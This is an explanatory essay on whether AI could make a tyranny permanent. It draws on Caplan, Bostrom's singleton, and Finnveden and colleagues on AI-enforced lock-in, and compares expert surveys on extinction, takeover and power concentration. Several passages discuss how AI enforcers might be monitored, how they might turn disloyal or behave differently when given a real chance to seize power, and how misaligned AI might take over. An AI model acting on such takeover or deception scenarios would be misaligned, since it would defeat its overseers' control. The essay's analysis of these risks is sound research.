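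Caplan points out that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China was most secure when it worked worst, which suggests that poor performance does not explain why it changed. Communist rule was safe while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for totalitarian policies.

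Caplan thinks totalitarian leaders lost faith in their systems mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world, where people were obviously richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders ignorant by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until a foreign power can remove it at little risk.

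A totalitarian government of the whole world would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even help it survive, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century, provided none of them liberalised.

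New technology could help a regime choose loyal successors or avoid needing any. Caplan suggests that a regime could use brain scans or genetic tests to keep secret sceptics out of the party, drugs to make people docile, and life extension to keep its leader alive. He expects better surveillance to help much less. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and a camera can't expose an official who hides his doubts until he reaches the top.

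Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork, but they show how much of his fear concerns world government. They also imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 25% already equals his overall estimate of 5%.

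The chapter mentions AI only in a footnote. Bostrom suggested in a paper that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subdue the others, and Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that. His reply is weaker if AI can speed up AI research, as Davidson and colleagues expect, because the leading project could pull further ahead while its rivals were still copying its earlier work.

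### The singleton

Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a wider class of arrangements that includes the one Caplan fears. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

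If a singleton turns out badly, nobody outside it can correct it, because there are no other countries. When one country among many adopts a ruinous system, Bostrom notes, others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions and examples may eventually reach those who stay.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He says a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. But a singleton isn't permanent by definition, because a regime that can stop every threat this century could later lose that power.

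### How AI could preserve a regime

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stop such power from fading. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers used AGI to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. The institution need not be cruel, since its founders might want it to protect democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

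The founders would first have to record their aims in enough detail to guide later decisions. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders could answer new questions on their behalf. So could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learned to make one. The institution could store identical copies of either on different continents, so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

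A tyranny backed by AI could repair small random faults in its data by comparing several copies and trusting the majority. If, for illustration, each copy had an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the majority of three copies would be wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability would fall to about 0.001%, and each further pair would make an error roughly thirty times less likely.

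AI systems that run a country have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their aims, even if the original system is stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could start up fresh copies of the original system for every important decision, explain the situation to them in different ways, and check that they agree. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept unsettling the AI systems, a sufficiently cautious regime could ban it, or even halt philosophical and technological progress.

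A tyranny backed by AI would not need its subjects' work, so a strike or a mutiny could not bring it down. It could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, computer hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. If the price fell sixfold every decade, at the slow end of the historical range that Finnveden and colleagues cite, it would be about $400 a year after thirty years. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely, because it would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons, setting up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

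The table lists the main sources of instability that Finnveden and colleagues identify in past states, and what would have to be true for AI to remove each one.

| What destabilised past states | How a future regime could avoid it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign invasion, or the example of freer countries | It governs the whole world | Most of the major powers join it or submit |
| Leaders who age and die | AI systems that don't age preserve its aims | The systems go on interpreting those aims in the same way |
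| New technologies that favour new values | It keeps overwhelming control of AI, or stops research | No invention lets a weak group overpower it |
| Coups and revolutions | AI replaces soldiers, officials and workers | The AI systems stay loyal |

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing aims and resisting attack solid. They are less sure that anyone can align the AI systems and keep them aligned, and they admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They expect a tyrant to face an easier alignment problem than the one that worries MIRI, because roughly human-level AI would be enough and a regime without competitors could use slow and expensive methods to test it. If nobody solves alignment in time, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which wouldn't restore anyone's freedom.

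Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of lock-in when he argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided a much fuller argument, but it depends on reliably loyal AI systems, which nobody has yet built.

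### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has a constant chance *h* of ending each year, it survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. Small differences in *h* greatly change this probability over long periods.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half of such regimes have ended after | Share that survive 100 years | Share that survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
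| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

Even the most durable of these regimes isn't permanent. A regime with a 0.01% chance of ending each year lasts 10,000 years on average. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

A regime that faces a constant chance of ending each year, however small, will eventually fall. It can have a real prospect of lasting forever only if that chance keeps shrinking, and Finnveden and colleagues describe how this could happen. The rulers might first secure their position for a few decades, use those decades to secure the next few centuries, and so on. They wouldn't need all the technology at the start, or have to decide at once exactly which values to preserve.

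Suppose a regime begins with a 2% yearly chance of ending, and this chance halves every twenty years. The probability that it never falls is 0.98²⁰ × 0.99²⁰ × 0.995²⁰ and so on, or about 45%. If the chance halves only once a century, that probability is about 2%. Both regimes look equally fragile at first, so an observer in the early years could learn little about whether a regime would last from how secure its rulers seemed. How quickly the rulers were removing the remaining threats would matter more.

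### How long autocrats stay in power

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, has used databases of political leaders to study how autocrats lose power. An interview quoted under Cotton-Barratt's *Against immortality?* (2022) gives some of his results. Authoritarian leaders stay in power for about twelve years on average, and he estimates that they would last only about four years longer if they didn't age. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as he gets rid of his competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most fall to the people around them.

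Sandberg's average of sixteen years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of falling of about 6%. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan saw an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had made himself immortal, and that Sandberg disagreed. To have an 80% chance of lasting the seven decades or so since his death, Stalin would have needed a yearly chance of falling of about 0.3%, roughly a twentieth of the rate Sandberg's average implies. The comparison isn't quite fair to Caplan, because Stalin had already survived the dangerous early years and killed most of his rivals.

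The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt finds Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because he worries about the rare dictator who would last, not the average one. If 2% of dictators could work out how to hold a country for a thousand years, he doubts that the data would reveal it. A calculation supports his doubt. If a hundred dictators don't age and each has a one-in-sixteen chance of falling every year, about 52 will still be in power after ten years. If two of them can never fall and the rest face the same risk, the number is about 53. Nobody could reliably detect that difference, but after a century the two immovable dictators would probably be the only ones left.

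An autocratic regime can outlast its leader, and when it falls, another autocracy often replaces it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, introduced a data set of 280 autocratic regimes, which existed between 1946 and 2010 according to the QoG catalogue of political data. About half of all the regime changes were from one autocracy to another. If autocratic regimes fell at 2% a year and half of them gave way to new autocracies, countries would leave autocracy at only about 1% a year. Half of the countries would still be autocracies after 69 years, although half of the original regimes would have fallen after about 35.

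These records may be a poor guide to a regime backed by AI. Every autocrat in them relied on human soldiers and officials, and none ruled the whole world. The data on regimes also cover only 65 years, far too short a period to show whether any of them could have lasted a thousand. On the other hand, governing the whole world might create new kinds of failure. The data show that autocrats have usually been insecure, but not whether they would still be if most of the conditions they ruled under changed at once.

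### What could still bring such a regime down

Sandberg's results suggest that rivals within the ruling group would be the most obvious threat. A dictator with loyal machines wouldn't need human colleagues, but he would probably have needed some to take power, and any of them might try to change the machines' orders before he had full control. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers who disagree could jointly build AI systems that enforce a compromise, but each ruler would have to trust the systems and the people who built them. Even if the group fell apart, the winner might be another tyrant, so rivalry threatens any particular ruler more than the tyranny itself.

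The machines could also be disloyal. Comparing copies protects a regime from faults that occur independently, but copies of one AI system come from the same training and would share any flaw it produced. If there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw affects all the copies, running five thousand of them does not reduce that chance. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing the systems in simulated crises and inspecting their internal workings. MIRI's doubts about testing also apply here, because a system may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to seize power. If the enforcers overthrew their ruler, the human tyranny would end, but its subjects might be no freer.

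Finnveden and colleagues see cybersecurity as the main uncertainty in a regime's defences, since an attack on a centralised system could do worldwide damage, while the same attack would do less in a divided world. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are bad at anticipating disasters because people who report bad news risk looking disloyal. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers that had no fear of punishment might be more honest, unless the regime had trained them to agree with it.

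Natural disasters seem a smaller threat to such a regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. A regime that faced only that risk each century would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect a society run by AI to do better, because it could survive years without sunlight on nuclear power or stored energy. A shock large enough to destroy a world government might also kill most of the people it ruled, so humanity wouldn't always recover when a tyranny ended.

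Rulers can also change their minds. Deng served under Mao and Khrushchev under Stalin, and both relaxed the systems they took over. If a ruler kept the power to change his regime's aims, he might relent over a very long life, even if the regime were secure against everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could never alter themselves.

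Some rulers might try to make their regimes outlast them anyway. A dictator who expected to die could fear a softer successor, just as Stalin's admirers had reason to fear Khrushchev. Finnveden and colleagues give a less sinister motive. If AI greatly sped up technological and political change, rulers might need extremely stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives, and making those institutions last far longer might take little extra effort. AI could also weaken the motive for reform that Caplan describes. If machines made repression cheap and the economy rich, a ruler would give up less by continuing it.

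### Catastrophe and the loss of recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) treats the claim that AI might help someone seize the world as separate from the claim that their rule could be permanent, and holds that each needs its own evidence. It distinguishes a catastrophe from the permanent loss of any realistic way to recover. One permanent outcome it considers is human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and every realistic means of regaining it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous.

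Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims a tyranny would be permanent has to explain why its subjects could never restore their influence. It isn't enough to show that they had failed to do so by some date, or that an analyst thought their chances were poor. They also ask anyone who gives a probability of recovery to state the period it covers. Over an unlimited period, a regime with a constant yearly chance of ending is certain to fall. The regime above whose risk halves every twenty years has a 55% chance of ever falling, so permanent loss would be the more likely outcome only if its risk shrank faster.

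They express the distinction in a formula. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding every permanent outcome once it has happened, the probability of a catastrophe that becomes existential is

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

Suppose two analysts both see a 10% chance that someone uses AI to establish a world dictatorship, and count that as the catastrophe. One thinks people would have a 90% chance of recovering, which makes the existential risk 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The other puts the chance of recovery at 20%, which makes the risk 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Their estimates of existential risk differ by a factor of eight, even though they agree on how likely the dictatorship is. The formula leaves out permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, such as those from gradual disempowerment, and Sienicki and Sienicki add those separately.

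How little influence people have today is separate from whether they could regain it. Ordinary Soviet citizens had almost no say in how Stalin governed, but the harshest form of his system ended soon after his death. People in a comfortable, automated society might have more say than those citizens did and still be losing it permanently.

Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment fits AI takeover more easily than human tyranny. A dictator is human, so if he decides everything, humanity has in one sense kept its influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that anyone measuring human influence would have to specify how it is distributed among people. Anyone who counts a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment must therefore hold that it matters how many people share that influence.

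## How likely experts judge each outcome to be

The probability of permanent tyranny depends on how likely someone is to set up such a regime and how likely it is to last. Surveys of experts rarely separate the two. The main surveys also don't collect the same people's estimates of how likely extinction, tyranny and the loss of human identity are within the same period, so the probabilities people quote in this debate are mostly estimates of different things.

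### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

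Each expert rated the severity of risks only in their own field, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI whose decisions people can't explain. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for "business as usual", where governments and organisations add no new protections specific to AI, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm, with 95% intervals where the main results include them.

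| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | More than 5% | 5–10% |

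The 17% for misalignment is the 9% that remained after mitigations plus the 8 points they removed. The ranges in the last two rows are inferred from the overall results, in which all 24 risks stayed above 5% with mitigations but only five stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%.

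The order of the risks is much less certain than the decimal places suggest, because the interval for power centralization contains every other central estimate in the table. The intervals also show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't account for mistakes that all the experts share.

Saeri and colleagues choose their five most severe risks by average severity across all five levels, and the list includes false information but not misalignment. Misalignment would rank above false information if the ranking used only the probability of catastrophe. A risk that will almost certainly do moderate harm can have the same average severity as one that will probably do little harm but might be disastrous. People who worry about extinction care mostly about the second kind.

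The experts gave power centralization and misalignment almost the same probability under business as usual, but expected mitigations to reduce misalignment slightly more. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. But the difference between 11% and 9% is small, and the experts may have had different policies in mind, since the researchers described the mitigations only briefly to avoid anchoring their answers.

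### Causes and outcomes in the results

Most of the 24 categories describe a cause or a type of system, each of which could lead to several outcomes. None corresponds to extinction, permanent tyranny or the loss of human identity.

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems that are good at tasks such as deception, cyber offence and weapons design, whether the cause is malicious people, misaligned AI or an accident, so its 21.5% is not an estimate of AI takeover. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon could belong in either category. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which is a structural risk in the terms used earlier for causes.

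The category that sounds closest to tyranny, "power centralization", also includes "unfair distribution of benefits". An expert could therefore have given it a high probability of catastrophe because they expected a huge financial loss, without expecting anyone to lose the right to vote. Government use of AI to watch and censor citizens would fall under a separate category, which covers disinformation, surveillance and influence.

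Loss of human agency is the category closest to loss of human identity. Its definition includes people who feel disempowered, can no longer shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled because they leave decisions to AI. But purpose and agency are not among the ten areas of harm on the severity scale, which include deaths, money, civil rights and privacy. An expert who thought a safe, rich and aimless society would be a catastrophe had no obvious way to record that view. Saeri and colleagues recognise a similar problem with harm to AI systems themselves, and warn readers not to take the low ratings for that risk as evidence that it is unimportant. The ratings for loss of agency seem to need the same caution.

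The experts differed widely in their comments on misalignment. One thought that by 2030 the most advanced AI could work alone on engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would make sustained attacks on critical infrastructure possible. Others thought AI had no real goals of its own. The average of about 17% may be close to few of the individual estimates, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

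The probabilities also can't be added together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same event caused all 18 catastrophes, the chance would be 10%. The study didn't include a question about this combined probability.

### Lock-in on the severity scale

In the Delphi study, harm was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, threatened humanity's existence, cost at least $100 billion, ended democracy worldwide, or led to "authoritarian lock-in". MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so a risk counted as catastrophic if it reached that level in any one of the ten areas.

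These outcomes differ greatly in scale. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. A million deaths is below Chin's threshold of several million for a global catastrophe, and far below the 800 million that Grey and Segerie use. Saeri and colleagues raised the study's financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year.

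They doubt that the examples at each level are equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. An invented breakdown of two of their results shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 18% for power centralization consists of 10 points for lock-in, 1 point for disasters that kill more than 100 million people, and 7 points for smaller catastrophes, while the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities consists of 2, 4 and 15.5 points for the same three outcomes.

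| Where lock-in belongs | What the row measures | Dangerous capabilities | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a million deaths, as in the study | Catastrophic harm | 21.5% | 18% |
| One level lower | Catastrophic harm | 19.5% | 8% |
| In a new top level, with more than 100 million deaths | Harm at the new top level | 6% | 11% |

Moving lock-in down a level more than halves the figure for power centralization, while moving it up to a new top level makes power centralization the greater danger. The experts' forecasts are the same in all three rows, so the ranking changes because of a moral judgement about how bad lock-in is, which was built into the scale rather than made by the experts.

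The level below catastrophic already includes "authoritarian takeover", so the scale separates takeovers that last from those that may not. That is the right distinction, but it is hard to apply by 2030, because any regime that seized power after the survey would be at most five years old, too young for anyone to tell whether it could ever fall. An expert who gave points to lock-in was therefore also forecasting what would happen long after 2030.

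### Surveys on extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its survey methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 survey, which drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

For one question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. For example, five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would also have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

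The question combines extinction with AI takeover, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% belongs to each. Its wording also leaves unclear whether human tyranny counts, since a dictatorship would still leave a human in power. A respondent who feared permanent tyranny most could reasonably have answered either 50% or 0%, depending on how they read the question.

In a separate question about authoritarian control, more than half of the survey's respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Their answers don't show how likely they thought it was, because people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely. An expert might worry more about a 2% chance of endless tyranny than a 20% chance of a costly cyberattack.

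In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers who work on AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to judge how likely various scenarios were to have been responsible, including a takeover by superintelligence, a war and misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably, and no scenario was a clear favourite. Their answers are useful for comparing causes, but can't be compared directly with ordinary forecasts, because they assume that a catastrophe has happened. Someone who thinks misuse would be responsible for 20% of such catastrophes puts the risk from misuse at 2% if they think the overall risk is 10%, and at 10% if they think it is 50%.

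In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events over months or a few years) tried to persuade one another with arguments. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

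Tournament forecasts for the shorter period are also far lower than the Delphi panel's. Saeri and colleagues put them at 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Much of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths in the Persuasion Tournament, compared with one million for the panel. Some probably comes from who answered, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

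### Individual estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Fortune quotes Hubinger as saying that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

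Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so he knows more than most people about how well current methods work. But his figure is one person's judgement in a short post, and it is a minimum, not a central estimate. He didn't explain how he reached it or what he assumed governments would do.

Other researchers have given much higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The overall risk could be much lower than 70%, depending on how likely those measures are and how well they work. In a hypothetical case where regulation has an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%,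 the overall risk would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. Williams may hold different assumptions.

### Why the estimates can't be ranked

The table lists the main estimates. It includes nonplus's 23% estimate for rule by a very small group because the surveys have no comparable figure for permanent human rule.

| Source | Outcome | Conditions | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, a $100 billion loss, lock-in or similar | No new AI-specific protections | 5 years | 21.5% (mean) |
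| Saeri and colleagues, power centralization | The same | The same | 5 years | 18.0% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | None stated | To 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | None stated | To 2100 | About 0.4% (median) |
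| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | None stated | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% |
| Nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century, and alignment solved | None stated | 23% |

The table's figures for rule by a tiny group (23%) and extinction (3%) rest on different assumptions, so they don't show which is more likely. The 23%, from nonplus, assumes that superintelligence arrives and that developers align it, which removes the main route to extinction. The tournament's 3% includes futures where neither happens. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities also covers disasters that leave more than 99.9% of people alive, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's estimate of how likely AI is to end humanity.

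The averages aren't directly comparable. The Delphi study reports means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the tournament reports medians. The AI Impacts survey's mean of 16.2% is for extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time, whereas the Delphi panel's similar figure of 17% for misalignment is for harm before 2030 that could be as limited as a large financial loss.

Estimates for different periods can sometimes still be compared. The chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance in the next ten years, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure must therefore put the century's risk above 10%, more than three times the AI experts' median in the tournament. The two estimates disagree, though some of the gap may reflect what people learned about AI between 2022 and 2026. Both cover only extinction, so they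 don't show whether extinction or tyranny is more likely.

A useful comparison would require asking one group of experts about each outcome separately, with the same deadline and assumptions, and asking whether people could recover from it. The Delphi study comes closest because it used the same period and scenarios for every risk, but different experts rated different risks. Eighty participants called themselves experts on power centralization and 125 on misalignment, though some may have belonged to both groups.

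All 272 experts answered one question about the whole list, choosing up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Fewer than a third of the experts chose any single risk, so they agreed far less about priorities than a list of top risks suggests.

### Who answers, and how accurate they are

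People who study a danger may have chosen that work because they were already worried about it. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than others, and that asking people only about their own fields may raise the estimates further. They can trace the response rate for only part of the panel. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, mentions panellists from banks, universities, governments and AI safety institutes. This variety of workplaces helps, but 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

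General surveys of AI researchers may have a different bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people might expect powerful AI soon, which could make them either more or less worried about it. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce bias and checked how participation varied between groups, but such checks cannot reveal the opinions of people who did not reply.

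Selection could have a large effect on survey estimates. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to the self-selected audience, though the wording and answer format also differed and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

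Expert opinion can also change quickly. In 2022, AI researchers' median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. Rapid progress may have justified the change, but a median that moves 13 years in one year is a weak basis for precise estimates of what such machines would do.

The usual way to test forecasters is to check whether the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be alive afterwards to check the forecasts. Forecasts of permanent tyranny are almost as hard to test, because nobody could ever confirm that a tyranny was permanent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts also have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence.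 Superforecasters have good track records on questions that resolve within a few years, but skill at predicting an election may not carry over to a technology without precedent.

The Delphi forecasts are easier to check because they end in 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm and the other six at least 5%, the average number that do so should be at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, even if the risks are closely connected. If none had done so by 2030, the panel would look somewhat too pessimistic, though not clearly wrong, because connected risks might all fail to materialise together. Governments might also have acted in the meantime, which would make the outcome an unfair test of forecasts that assume business as usual.

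## Measures that reduce one danger and increase another

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another, so whether it seems worthwhile depends on which outcomes an analyst counts. Suppose governments consider placing all frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) under one authority. In this invented example, this would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 7%, because developers would no longer race one another. It would also raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 5% to 9%, because whoever controlled the authority would control the technology. The two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added, and the combined risk would rise from 15% to 16%.

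| What the analyst counts | Risk without the authority | Risk with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 10% | 7% | It helps |
| Extinction and tyranny, as equally bad | 15% | 16% | It does harm |
| Both, with tyranny half as bad | 12.5% | 11.5% | It helps |

The authority lowers extinction risk by three percentage points and raises tyranny risk by four, so it does more harm than good if tyranny is more than three-quarters as bad as extinction. In the earlier example, where a good future scored 100 and a permanent tyranny 5, tyranny was 95% as bad.

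Whether the measure is worthwhile also depends on the forecasts. If the authority raised the risk of tyranny only to 7%, the total would fall from 15% to 14%, and even someone who considered both outcomes equally bad would favor the measure. Experts can't forecast with that much precision. In the Delphi study, the interval for catastrophic harm from power centralization alone ran from about 12% to 25%.

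### One central project or many developers

Some plans would merge the leading western AI companies into a single project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares this with keeping several projects. A single project would have no western rival to beat, so it would be under less pressure to neglect safety. It would also have fewer security systems for a thief to break into and could spend more on each.

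Having several projects instead of one also increases the chance that something goes wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 3% chance of building a system that took over, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Projects that used the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

The objection to a merger is that it would remove the organisations best able to restrain the project. Rival companies have the expertise to spot abuses, including secret loyalties, and a commercial motive to expose them. They also compete to sell advanced AI, which keeps the public's access from falling too far behind the developers'. A government could order a single project to sell its services widely and submit to checks and balances. But Forethought points out that such rules would be easier to abandon than competition,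 and asks what would stop so powerful a project from ignoring them.

Even the gain in safety is uncertain. China might respond by centralising its own AI work, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. If the United States had merged its AI companies to beat China, its leaders might also find it politically harder to pause at the most dangerous moment.

Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising AI development in one project is very unclear, but guesses that it is probably bad because it concentrates power. That guess depends partly on a belief that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%, and the note doesn't model the trade-off. Someone who put that risk above 90%, as MIRI's leaders do, could agree with every point about power and still prefer one project if it reduced the risk even modestly. The forum post *AI centralization and the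 one ring* deliberately argues only against centralisation, but acknowledges that it may be harder to reach agreement on high safety standards when there are many developers.

Other designs fall between the two. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed that a network of laboratories in several countries research safe and defensive AI, which would prevent any one government from controlling the work.

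Nobody has run an AGI project of any of these kinds, so the case for each rests on argument alone. A mistake could be hard to correct. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, which would make its internal rules as important as a constitution.

### Open or restricted model weights

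A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without permission, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model.

People who fear the concentration of power have good reason to want open weights, because a published model stays available even if its developer or a government later wants to cut off an opponent. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded to calls for a slowdown by asking for an industry that is not "controlled by a handful of entities" and in which both open and closed models can thrive, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

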